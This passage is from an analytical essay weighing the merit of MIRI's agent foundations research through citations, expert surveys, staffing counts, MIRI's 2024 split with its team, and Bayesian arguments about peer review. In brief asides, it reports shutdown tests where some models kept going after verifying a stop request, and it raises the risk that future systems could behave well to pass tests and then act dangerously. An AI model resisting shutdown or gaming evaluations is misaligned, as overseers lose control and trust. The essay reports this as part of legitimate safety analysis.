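The two communities had some contact. Nayebi credits the style of argument to a 2021 essay by John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations outside MIRI. Richens and colleagues also cite Wentworth, for his criticism of an older theorem that any good controller must be a model of what it controls. A post from an agent foundations fellowship, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, in turn treats an earlier DeepMind result as part of Wentworth's programme. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper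 by people who build large models, cites the newer theorem as a reason to train language models to simulate the environments in which AI agents work.

This convergence is decent evidence that theorems about agents in general can interest people who train them. It supports MIRI's choice of subject more than its answers, since Richens and colleagues needed neither logical induction nor reflective oracles. It also weakens one case for funding MIRI, because MIRI's work on such results makes less difference if other researchers would reach them anyway.

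Richens and colleagues asked what every competent agent must have learned, whereas MIRI mainly asked how an ideal agent should reason. Their results are closer to Wentworth's goal of a theory that could predict any agent, a goal Rice and Manheim had not found any MIRI researcher defending. The theorems give little support to MIRI's work on logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection.

### What inflates a count and what it misses

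Citations within one community can make a work look more widely accepted than it is. Suppose 50 alignment researchers each write four papers a year and cite the same founding paper in a quarter of them. It will gain 50 citations a year even if nobody else has read it. Counting only papers from outside the community would correct for this, but the boundary is hard to draw. Duclaux and colleagues, except Schölkopf, all list an affiliation with EuroSafeAI, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner received money from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on cooperation between AI systems. Whether these papers count as outside work depends on how strict the definition is.

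Citation counts also miss a lot. Conference papers have cited Wentworth's essay, but people who build on a forum post usually do so in another forum post, which most citation indexes ignore. People can also study a result without publishing anything about it. A seminar in Cambridge, for example, spent a session on Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm. Researchers may also cite a later paper instead of the original source. Someone who uses the bounded version of FairBot may cite only Critch, and someone who uses the reflective oracles may in future cite only Meulemans and colleagues.

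For some years MIRI also limited how much of its work could be cited. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them, so that its researchers could think without first asking whether an idea might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. Some work still came out, including the preprint of *Embedded Agency*, but nobody outside could use, test or cite the rest. Outsiders therefore had no evidence of the private work's quality, and its lack of citations does not count against it. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the main research programme it had kept private had largely failed, so publishing it would probably have brought fewer citations than MIRI's supporters might have hoped.

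## How alignment researchers, funders and MIRI itself have voted with their time

By the time MIRI gave up on its private programme, alignment research had grown into a small profession. Its members already believe that advanced AI could be dangerous, so if they ignore agent foundations, it can't be because they see no problem to solve. They are also much more likely than other machine-learning researchers to have come across MIRI's papers. Their opinions of the work are therefore better informed, but not neutral, since most of them have research directions of their own to promote.

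### How specialists rate it

The most detailed ratings come from *Expert Survey*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran between December 2024 and March 2025. It invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written papers it picked as examples of each kind of safety research, and 53 took part. They chose the fields they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each kind of work, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of damage. The one on tractability was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey ranked 76 kinds of work by the product of their two average ratings.

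| Kind of work | Importance (raters) | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 | 4 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 | 47 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 | 53 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 | 54 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 | 59 |
| Recursive reward modelling | 3.22 (9) | 3.13 | 63 |
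| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 | 69 |

Embedded agency is the closest match to agent foundations, and the survey's example of it was Demski and Garrabrant's preprint. Decision theory is a looser match because the survey's example of it did not come from MIRI.

The raters, who had chosen theoretical safety as a field they knew, were lukewarm about embedded agency. Their average of 3.55 is about halfway between "neutral" and "agree". The two-year horizon does not explain the low rank, because embedded agency would come 58th on importance alone. But only 11 people rated it. If their answers had a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.6, so the true average among such researchers could be from 3.0 to 4.1. More than half of the 76 kinds of work have averages in that range.

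The bottom two rows are more surprising. Recursive reward modelling breaks a hard task into parts that are easier to judge, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces some human judgements with an AI's. Both grew out of training on human feedback, which is close to the approach Dewey preferred to HRAD, yet both ranked below embedded agency. Iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's proposal for using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones, did better. Six of the specialists' top ten choices were better ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities.

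A larger survey found similar views on theory in general. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the views of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong, where MIRI's ideas are well known. The researchers were most excited about evaluations and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), followed by practical ways of making current models behave, plans to have AI systems solve alignment themselves, and lastly theoretical approaches. The theoretical category was broader than agent foundations, since it included provably safe designs and corrigibility, one of the MIRI topics that outsiders had liked best.

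About 60% of the respondents had been in the field for less than two years, so they entered it after MIRI had begun to withdraw from alignment research. They named about two dozen organisations they worked for, and MIRI was not among them.

The same people generally doubted that alignment research was on track to succeed, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. Berg's group has a stake in this explanation, since its company, AE Studio, pursues neglected approaches that the group would mostly class as theory. Still, respondents did not expect the research that most excited them to be enough, which makes it harder to treat the ranking as a guide to what will work.

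### How many people do it

A September 2025 tally of AI safety organisations counted about 620 full-time equivalents in technical work. Only eight (1.3%) were at organisations classed as agent foundations: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. Adding up the same list gives about 120 at interpretability organisations and 100 at organisations that specialise in evaluations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* also put evaluations at more than 100.

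These figures are rough. The compiler searched the web for organisations, with help from an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff numbers from its website and gave all its staff a single label. All 40 people counted at Anthropic, for example, were labelled as working on interpretability. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that its count of ten should have been about 18. The method is especially likely to undercount agent foundations, because it mostly misses people who work alone or at organisations known for something else. Even if four times as many people worked on agent foundations as the compiler counted, they would make up only about 5% of the field.

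Large companies have employed few people to do this work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) classed agent foundations as a form of "safety by design" and found two company papers in that category. Google's later work on reflective oracles and embedded agency shows some interest in the subject there, which a count of organisations would miss.

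As of July 2022, Open Philanthropy had made no new grant to MIRI since 2020. Within two years, MIRI no longer employed an agent foundations team. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of who funded agent foundations in 2025 or 2026.

### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI's own choices are especially informative because its leaders knew the formal research well and had strong reasons to keep believing in it. In 2017 they stopped putting it first and turned to new research directions that involved much more engineering. Soares described this newer programme in December 2020 as having "largely failed". He was not referring to agent foundations, which MIRI had continued to support on a smaller scale.

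MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it decided in 2023 to work for an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI, with research as a lower priority. It did so after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turned out to be more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and the public more receptive. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explained that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments.

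The agent-foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI said Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work yielding significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial services, but decided it made the most sense to part ways. They praised the team's "stellar work" and called it a true attempt at one of humanity's most important problems.

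This explanation is about time, but MIRI also said that the whole field had made too little progress. According to Bourgon, not much had been achieved relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and most other researchers were either working on topics beside the main difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. In December 2024 MIRI still said on its website that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". None of this means that MIRI judged agent foundations irrelevant. It did not leave agent foundations for machine-learning alignment, which it thought no better.

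But shortage of time cannot be the whole reason. One reader of the announcement pointed out that a pause in AI development is useful because it gives people extra time to do something in particular. An organisation campaigning for a pause might be expected to keep a team working on the problem in the meantime. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it themselves. The staff member also thought the work's existence was net-positive.

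That is a judgement by the people who started the work on its prospects, though not on its relevance. It is softened by Soares and Yudkowsky's belief that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They think humanity should first enhance human minds, perhaps by running them on computers, and leave the problem to the enhanced people. Someone with that view would probably have little hope for any team of ordinary researchers.

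One MIRI employee disagreed with the change in a dissent attached to Bourgon's post, arguing that research would be MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that it should use its experience of agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for regulators. In a discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, another employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The same employee also said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, so the praise was not automatic loyalty to an employer.

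Abram Demski, one of the researchers who left, wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* after a little over a month without a job. Much of Demski's research time in the first half of 2024 had gone to the discussions that led to the team's removal, and later to applying for grants and jobs. Demski invited readers to fund the work through small regular donations on Patreon. Another person was trying to find a legal home for the former team and expected to succeed for most of it, though the members had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. This person had drafted an open letter against the split but came to think the researchers would be better off raising their own money than staying in an organisation that had lost hope in their work.

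### The arguments behind the votes

The four cases for HRAD that Rice and Manheim collected help to explain how specialists who agree about the danger can disagree so much about the remedy. Dai has made the most modest one, incidental utility, by arguing that decision theory can reveal ways in which an AI's decision procedure might go wrong. The other three cases make HRAD the top priority, and Rice and Manheim reduce them to a single condition:

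AI safety matters **and** machine-learning safety research is unlikely to succeed **and** (an imprecise theory of rationality helps **or** a precise theory can be found and helps **or** a theory that predicts arbitrary agents can be found)

Each of the alternatives in brackets has supporters. Yudkowsky has argued for deconfusion by comparing the attempt to align AI without clearer concepts to aiming a rocket at the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. Demski expects people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Wentworth wants a theory that relates to AI systems as statistical mechanics relates to quantum mechanics. In principle one could calculate a gas's behaviour from the motion of its particles, but in practice nobody could predict much of interest without the higher-level theory.

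Critics mostly dispute the bracketed parts. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher, accepts that people are confused about minds and agency, but thinks that work on machine learning or cognitive psychology might clear up the confusion just as well. Shah objects that an imprecise theory cannot support further layers built on top of it. With a precise theory, for example, an economist might hope to get from individual preferences to markets and then from markets to inflation, but with an imprecise one would get only as far as markets. HRAD also has two steps to cover, from theory to machine learning and from there to a safe advanced system. Christiano suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy, in which case there is no precise theory to find.

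Dai has also raised the worry that a better theory of reasoning might help people build powerful AI sooner, or improve its capabilities faster than its safety. Dai gave this as a reason for giving up research on decision theory. The worry applies even if HRAD is only incidentally useful but, unlike the other objections, it counts against HRAD only if the theory is useful.

Clara Collier, a more recent critic, disputes the claim about machine-learning safety. Reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Asterisk* magazine, she complained that the technology had changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's argument had not. She argued that today's most capable systems may be easier to align than the hand-coded programs Yudkowsky had in mind, because they learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. A MIRI employee answered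 that the argument had never depended on the type of AI, and that deep learning makes matters worse because developers grow these systems without understanding how they work. Collier was criticizing MIRI's general case for alarm, not its work on logical induction or decision theory, but if she is right, there is much less reason to prioritize HRAD, however good its mathematics is.

### The 2016 forecast, ten years on

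Open Philanthropy's advisers had said that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI by 2036. Half the time between that judgment and 2036 has now passed. The part about deep learning looks right so far, because the leading AI systems of late 2026 are all large neural networks and no rival design that MIRI's theory might have suited better has appeared.

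It is less certain whether these systems will be transformative by the advisers' deadline. They do a good deal of skilled work, but they have not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of the alignment researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed in 2024 did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but the deadline is seven years after that. MIRI's own researchers mostly expected it before the deadline. Bourgon reported that in an internal poll most of them answered in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years, or 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one person who said 52.

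If the advisers' condition now looks likelier to hold, people who accepted their reasoning should rate HRAD lower than they did in 2016. Dewey, for example, gave HRAD a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI, largely because such AI might be quite unlike the systems of 2017. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he gave that possibility a 40% chance, and thought HRAD 50% likely to apply if it came true and 8% likely otherwise, which works out at about 25%. If the chance of a very different kind of AI has since dropped to 10%, the same calculation gives about 12%. Any similar inputs would also lower the estimate.

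The evidence above concerns only whether deep learning has succeeded, so it does not test the forecast, which was about what would follow if deep learning succeeded quickly. Testing that requires asking whether HRAD has helped anyone make a neural network safer. Logical induction and reflective oracles have led to more theory, some of it at Google, but to no training method. Corrigibility, the MIRI idea that has most influenced tests of real models, is not an HRAD topic. The advisers would have expected this, although a defender can fairly say that the theory was always meant for systems more capable than these models.

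MIRI's leaders also came to doubt that the work would pay off before advanced AI arrived. But the advisers had doubted from the start that deep learning systems would run into the problems MIRI was studying, while MIRI's leaders mainly concluded that nobody would solve those problems soon enough. Either belief would lead to the decision to stop, but only the advisers' makes the research look misdirected.

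### How the rival has fared

Dewey's preferred alternative was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Training on human feedback has clearly made AI useful, but it is harder to establish whether it has made capable systems safe.

A test that finds no dangerous behaviour does not prove a system safe. Delaney and colleagues noted that such a result would be even weaker evidence of safety if future systems could behave well to pass a test and then act dangerously once released.

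Dewey hoped that training would produce systems that let people correct them. The shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues are fairly encouraging, since the models obeyed the great majority of genuine requests to stop, but some carried on even after verifying a request. Developers also combine human feedback with other kinds of training, so the models are an imperfect test of what Dewey described.

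In 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI systems acting as alignment researchers worked on ten failures that researchers had already identified. Their best methods reduced the faults significantly, and the improvements carried over to new tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. This fits Dewey's expectation that people could notice problems in weaker systems and deal with them as they came up. Problems that nobody has noticed are harder to deal with, and were part of MIRI's reason for wanting a theory.

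Under Rice and Manheim's condition, machine-learning safety must be in trouble and one of the claims in brackets must also be true, so even a complete failure of machine-learning safety would not be enough to vindicate HRAD. Most of the researchers who told Berg and colleagues that the field was not on track seem to have accepted that machine-learning safety is in trouble without accepting any of those claims.

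### AI that can do mathematics

AI has become much better at mathematics since MIRI concluded that its researchers would run out of time. If AI can greatly shorten the mathematical work, a research programme that looked too slow in 2024 may now be fast enough.

The gain would probably be uneven. Some questions in agent foundations are already stated exactly, such as how long two copies of Critch's bounded FairBot must search for a proof before they are sure to cooperate. A system that proves theorems can work on those directly. But many of MIRI's problems need a definition more than a proof. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of when two programs count as running the same decision procedure, and a proof checker cannot check whether a proposed definition captures the right idea. AI could still help by quickly finding cases where a proposed definition fails.

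In the meantime, research with measurable targets may benefit most from automated researchers. Anthropic gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks as its automated researchers, and the people did worse than the best AI systems. Giving the AI systems human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. The benchmarks showed whether each method had worked, and agent foundations has very few tests of that kind.

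The person who drafted the open letter against MIRI's split had already argued in 2024 that theorists should have their questions ready in case AI became able to help with the research. Two years later AI can do much of the mathematics, but no one has yet surveyed alignment researchers on whether this has raised their opinion of agent foundations.

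## What a shortage of advocates shows about merit

Agent foundations has few advocates among machine-learning researchers and not many more among alignment researchers. How far this should lower anyone's opinion of the work depends on how likely the same shortage would be if the work were good. Bayes' rule makes the point exact. In its odds form, it is

P(promising | few advocates) / P(unpromising | few advocates) = [P(promising) / P(unpromising)] × [P(few advocates | promising) / P(few advocates | unpromising)]

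The left side is the odds that the work is promising, given the shortage. The first fraction on the right is the odds before anyone knew of the shortage, and the second is the likelihood ratio. The closer this ratio is to 0, the more the shortage counts against the work.

### Silence from people who have not read the work

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and each has a 2% chance of having read the work. A reader becomes an advocate with probability 20% if the work is promising and 5% if it is not. The expected number of advocates is then 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 4 for promising work and 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 for unpromising work. If the expected number is λ, the chance of seeing at most one advocate is approximately

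e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

This is 9% when λ is 4 and 74% when λ is 1, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.12. Someone who had given the work a 50% chance of being promising should now give it about 11%.

If only 0.2% of the researchers have read the work, the expected number of advocates falls to 0.4 for promising work and 0.1 for unpromising work. The chance of seeing at most one advocate is then 94% if the work is promising and over 99% if it is not, a ratio of about 0.94. The same person should lower their probability that the work is promising only from 50% to 48%. The same shortage of advocates that was strong evidence in the first case is almost no evidence here.

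Nobody has measured exposure to MIRI's papers, although the surveys suggest it is low. A person who thinks exposure rates of 2% and 0.2% are equally likely should average the chances of a shortage of advocates across the two rates before dividing them. The averages are 51% for promising work and 87% for unpromising work, a ratio of about 0.6.

A critic can fairly reply that exposure depends on merit, because researchers recommend papers they like. If promising work would have reached 2% of the field and unpromising work only 0.2%, the ratio is about 0.09, and obscurity counts against the work. This reply is stronger for a paper at a major conference, where the first readers are a fair sample of the field. MIRI published most of its work elsewhere, so recommendations would have had to spread well beyond the first readers.

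A funder can avoid the problem by paying people to read the work. If 12 people read it and none becomes an advocate, the ratio is 0.8¹² / 0.95¹², or about 0.13. That is nearly as strong as the evidence from all 1,000 researchers in the first case. This is why Open Philanthropy's small review deserves more attention than a survey of thousands. But most of the reviewers read only one or two papers, and the calculation treats their opinions as independent.

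### Opinions that share a source

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and worked out what a second opinion adds to a first. Suppose that X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

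If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when H is true, the second fraction is 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence about H. This holds even if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether or not H is true.

Suppose an adviser has a 60% chance of being unimpressed by promising work and a 90% chance of being unimpressed by unpromising work. One unimpressed adviser gives a likelihood ratio of 0.67 for promising over unpromising work. A second unimpressed adviser who judges independently lowers it to 0.44, but one who just repeats the first's opinion leaves it at 0.67.

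Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. An exception would be a case where Y chose to follow X after checking X's past judgements, since Y's agreement is then some evidence that X is reliable.

Most real opinions are partly independent. If the errors in n opinions all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as the average of

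n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, Open Philanthropy's four like-minded technical advisers would be worth 1.6 independent ones, and even a hundred people like them would be worth slightly less than two.

The advisers also spent a day comparing impressions, which may have brought their views closer together without making them more accurate. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied this effect at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. In 2025 the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before the authors' replies and the reviewers' discussion to 0.33 afterwards. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar score changes without adding any information about the papers, agreement still rose, to 0.26, but the share of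 selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussion, unlike the simulation, can correct mistakes, but the advisers' agreement after their meeting does not show that their discussion did so.

People's tastes affect which field they enter, so researchers in a field can share a taste without having influenced one another. Suppose 1,000 students could do well in either logic or machine learning, and 100 of them enjoy foundational questions. If 20 of those 100 choose machine learning, along with 450 of the other 900, only about 4% of the new machine-learning researchers will enjoy foundational questions, compared with 10% of the students. A poll of the field would find little enthusiasm for logical uncertainty, partly because people who might have liked it chose other fields.

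### Who counts as an expert?

The same sorting fills agent foundations with people who like it, so a well-informed panel is unlikely to be neutral. Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a field's main questions and the skill to answer new ones. In the weaker sense, an expert only needs to know the existing evidence and what other people have made of it. The specialist who reviewed MIRI's reflection paper was surely an expert on proof assistants in the strong sense. But nobody has shown that kind of expertise on whether HRAD would make advanced AI safer, because nobody has yet tried to use the finished theory on the systems MIRI had in mind. On that question, MIRI's researchers and its critics are all experts in the weak sense at best.

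Insiders' opinions are most informative when they go against the insiders' own inclinations. Suppose an insider has a 95% chance of keeping faith in a promising programme and an 85% chance of keeping faith in an unpromising one. Continued faith is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the programme is promising, but loss of faith is three times as likely if it is unpromising. By this reasoning, the pessimism of MIRI's leaders in 2024 is more informative than their earlier optimism, although part of that pessimism was about whether there was enough time.

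### Five ways for a novice to judge

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to choose between experts who disagree: settling the issue oneself and assessing the experts' reliability. Goldman focuses on reliability and lists five kinds of evidence about it, each of which a reader can apply to the dispute about MIRI.

One is how the experts argue. A novice who cannot check a technical claim may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not. MIRI does quite well by this measure. Soares replied publicly and at length to the 2016 reviews, and admitted the faults in the proof. But MIRI had its reputation to defend, while an anonymous reviewer whose commission is over has little reason to continue the debate. The debate is also hard to judge. *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a summary of the main public exchanges, notes that it is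 not clear what the two sides disagree about, so an objection may go unanswered because it misses the other side's position.

More experts side with the critics than with MIRI. Goldman thinks a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent, and he would not favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists. But MIRI's supporters can't easily claim to be more independent, since many of them worked together for years. Giving less weight to opinions that share a source would weaken both sides.

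Credentials and ratings by other experts also mostly favour the critics, who included computer science professors and researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI. But the best-rated individual, whose praise of logical induction preceded the 2017 grant, is on the other side. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because the people who award it certify that someone has mastered the methods they consider fundamental. Success in machine learning is therefore an excellent qualification for checking a proof about online learning, but a weaker one for judging whether machine learning needs a theory of ideal reasoning.

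Both sides had interests at stake. MIRI's researchers were paid to do this work, and the technical advisers had a research programme that might compete for the same money. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. People also tend to overrate their own work even when no sponsor is involved. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey in which authors gave their papers a median 70% chance of acceptance at NeurIPS, which accepted about a quarter.

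Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice cannot detect it by asking more members of the field. Machine-learning researchers have a career interest in their methods being enough, which might lead many of them to agree that they are, whether or not they are right.

Goldman's last test, past performance, may be the most useful. A claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check. For example, if an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, people there will be able to check the prediction by looking up. MIRI was early to warn about the problem of giving AI the right values, which many AI researchers now consider very important. The advisers have the better record on which kind of AI to prepare for, since deep learning still leads. Neither record settles whether a theory of ideal reasoning makes advanced AI safer, which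 is the question in dispute.

### How well do reviewers recognise good work?

In the opening example, a reader was four times as likely to become an advocate if the work was promising. Research on peer review gives some idea of whether readers are usually that discerning.

NeurIPS tested its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021. Each time, the organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the 2014 results, and Beygelzimer and colleagues report the 2021 results.

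| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither, including withdrawals | 101 | 580 |
| Chance that the other committee turned down an accepted paper | 49% | 51% |

Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35% of submissions in 2021. The real committees disagreed on fewer, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different with other reviewers.

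Strong enthusiasm was even harder to reproduce. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the 882 papers for a talk or a "spotlight", the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Advocating for a paper is more like choosing it for a spotlight than merely accepting it, so the number of advocates is probably a noisier measure than the number of people who find a paper sound. Agreement within a small group also does little to rule out chance, since on 24 papers each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Only two external reviewers read *Asymptotic Convergence*, so their shared low opinion of it could partly be luck.

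Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, found similar inconsistency at ICLR, using public ratings to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025. When checked against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, Huang's main model somewhat overestimated how consistent reviewing was. In Arbuzov and colleagues' model of the 2027 conference, a second set of reviewers would accept only 47% of the papers the first set accepted, compared with 32% if they chose at random, and reviewers would reject a quarter of the papers in the top tenth by quality. The model defines quality only as what reviewers' judgments have in common, so it cannot detect a mistake that they all make.

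Citations offer an imperfect outside check. Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation (0.05) between reviewers' scores for the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014 and the papers' citations seven years later. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Selection may explain part of the difference, because scores vary less among papers that have all passed the same cutoff. If they are right, a reviewer who finds a hole in a proof provides much better evidence than one who is merely not excited.

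Editors sometimes reject work that later becomes important. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts sent to three leading medical journals. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the journals accepted 62, and 757 of the 946 rejected papers appeared elsewhere. The accepted papers received more citations on average, but the 14 most cited papers had all been rejected.

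The rejected papers that found a publisher outnumbered the accepted ones by 12 to 1, so if the editors' choices had been unrelated to citations, there would have been about a 33% chance that the 14 most-cited papers had all been rejected. The result gives no sign that the editors could spot the very best papers, and no good evidence that they were biased against them.

Other journals' rejections look sounder. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts received, on average, 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that articles in a journal of social simulation averaged 34.4 citations, while manuscripts which that journal rejected and another published averaged 13.7. Rejection is therefore decent evidence against a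 typical paper, but much weaker evidence that a paper is not a rare exception, which is what MIRI's supporters think its work is.

### The penalty for novelty

MIRI's papers combine logic, probability and AI in an unusual way, and evaluators may score unusual work harshly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, who gave 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities.

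Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its subject keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They analyzed the 689 scores for applicants whose background they could take into account. In a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel. This simplifies the pattern, because a little novelty raised scores and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth.

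If a similar penalty halved a reader's chance of becoming an advocate, from 20% to 10% for promising work and from 5% to 2.5% for unpromising work, the ratio in the 2% example would rise from 0.12 to 0.45. The shortage of advocates would still be evidence against the work, but much weaker evidence. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that highly novel proposals turn out worse on average, in which case part of the penalty is sound judgement.

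In the experiment, evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the most distant evaluators and the closest. Boudreau and colleagues thought it more likely that specialists notice more faults than that they act out of self-interest, which did not fit the pattern. The reflection paper is an exception, since its specialist reviewer gave the warmest of the published reviews.

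### Neglected ideas that later triumphed

Defenders of any unpopular research programme can cite the history of neural networks. Interest in them fell sharply after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple networks in 1969. It revived in the 1980s and faded again in the 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others persisted, and in 2012 a network that Hinton built with two students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Nearly all leading AI systems now descend from this work, so most of the field was wrong about it for years.

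This is a good answer to anyone who says that neglect proves an idea worthless, but it doesn't show that neglected ideas are likely to succeed, because people remember the ones that did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 ideas eventually succeed. Thirty of those 100 first go through a decade of neglect, and so do 810 of the 900 failures. A neglected idea would then have a 30 in 840 chance of success, or about 3.6%, compared with 10% for ideas in general. Neglect would therefore be evidence against an idea, even though 30% of successful ideas had been neglected.

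Nobody has a complete count of neglected ideas in AI. The medical manuscripts come closer to a complete count, because Siler and colleagues started with every submission in their sample, not only the famous ones. The 14 celebrated rejections were under 2% of the rejected papers that were later published.

Unlike agent foundations, neural networks could also be tested on practical tasks, even when they were out of favour. In the 1990s, banks used them to read cheques. When the networks improved, sceptics could see it in the error rates without relying on expert judgement, which made the neglect much easier to reverse.

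### Which kind of relevance the shortage bears on

The lack of enthusiasm is most informative about whether the work is useful for present systems. A useful method would spread through software and colleagues even to people who never read the original paper, so low exposure doesn't explain the lack of enthusiasm well. However, MIRI had never promised that its work would help today's practitioners much.

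A shortage of advocates is weaker evidence about the merit of basic science, because few machine-learning researchers have read MIRI's papers and many of the best judges work in other disciplines. Reviews by people who did read the papers matter more, and these were mostly lukewarm.

A lack of enthusiasm is weakest as evidence about whether the work will help make future systems safe, because even careful readers have had no chance to learn which theories help with systems more capable than today's. Suppose each reader has a 6% chance of becoming an advocate if the work will eventually help and a 5% chance if it will not. Then even if 20 of the 1,000 researchers have read it, seeing at most one advocate is about 0.9 times as likely if the work will help as if it will not. On this question, the advisers' reasons for expecting deep learning systems to avoid MIRI's problems matter far more than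 the number of researchers who share their view.
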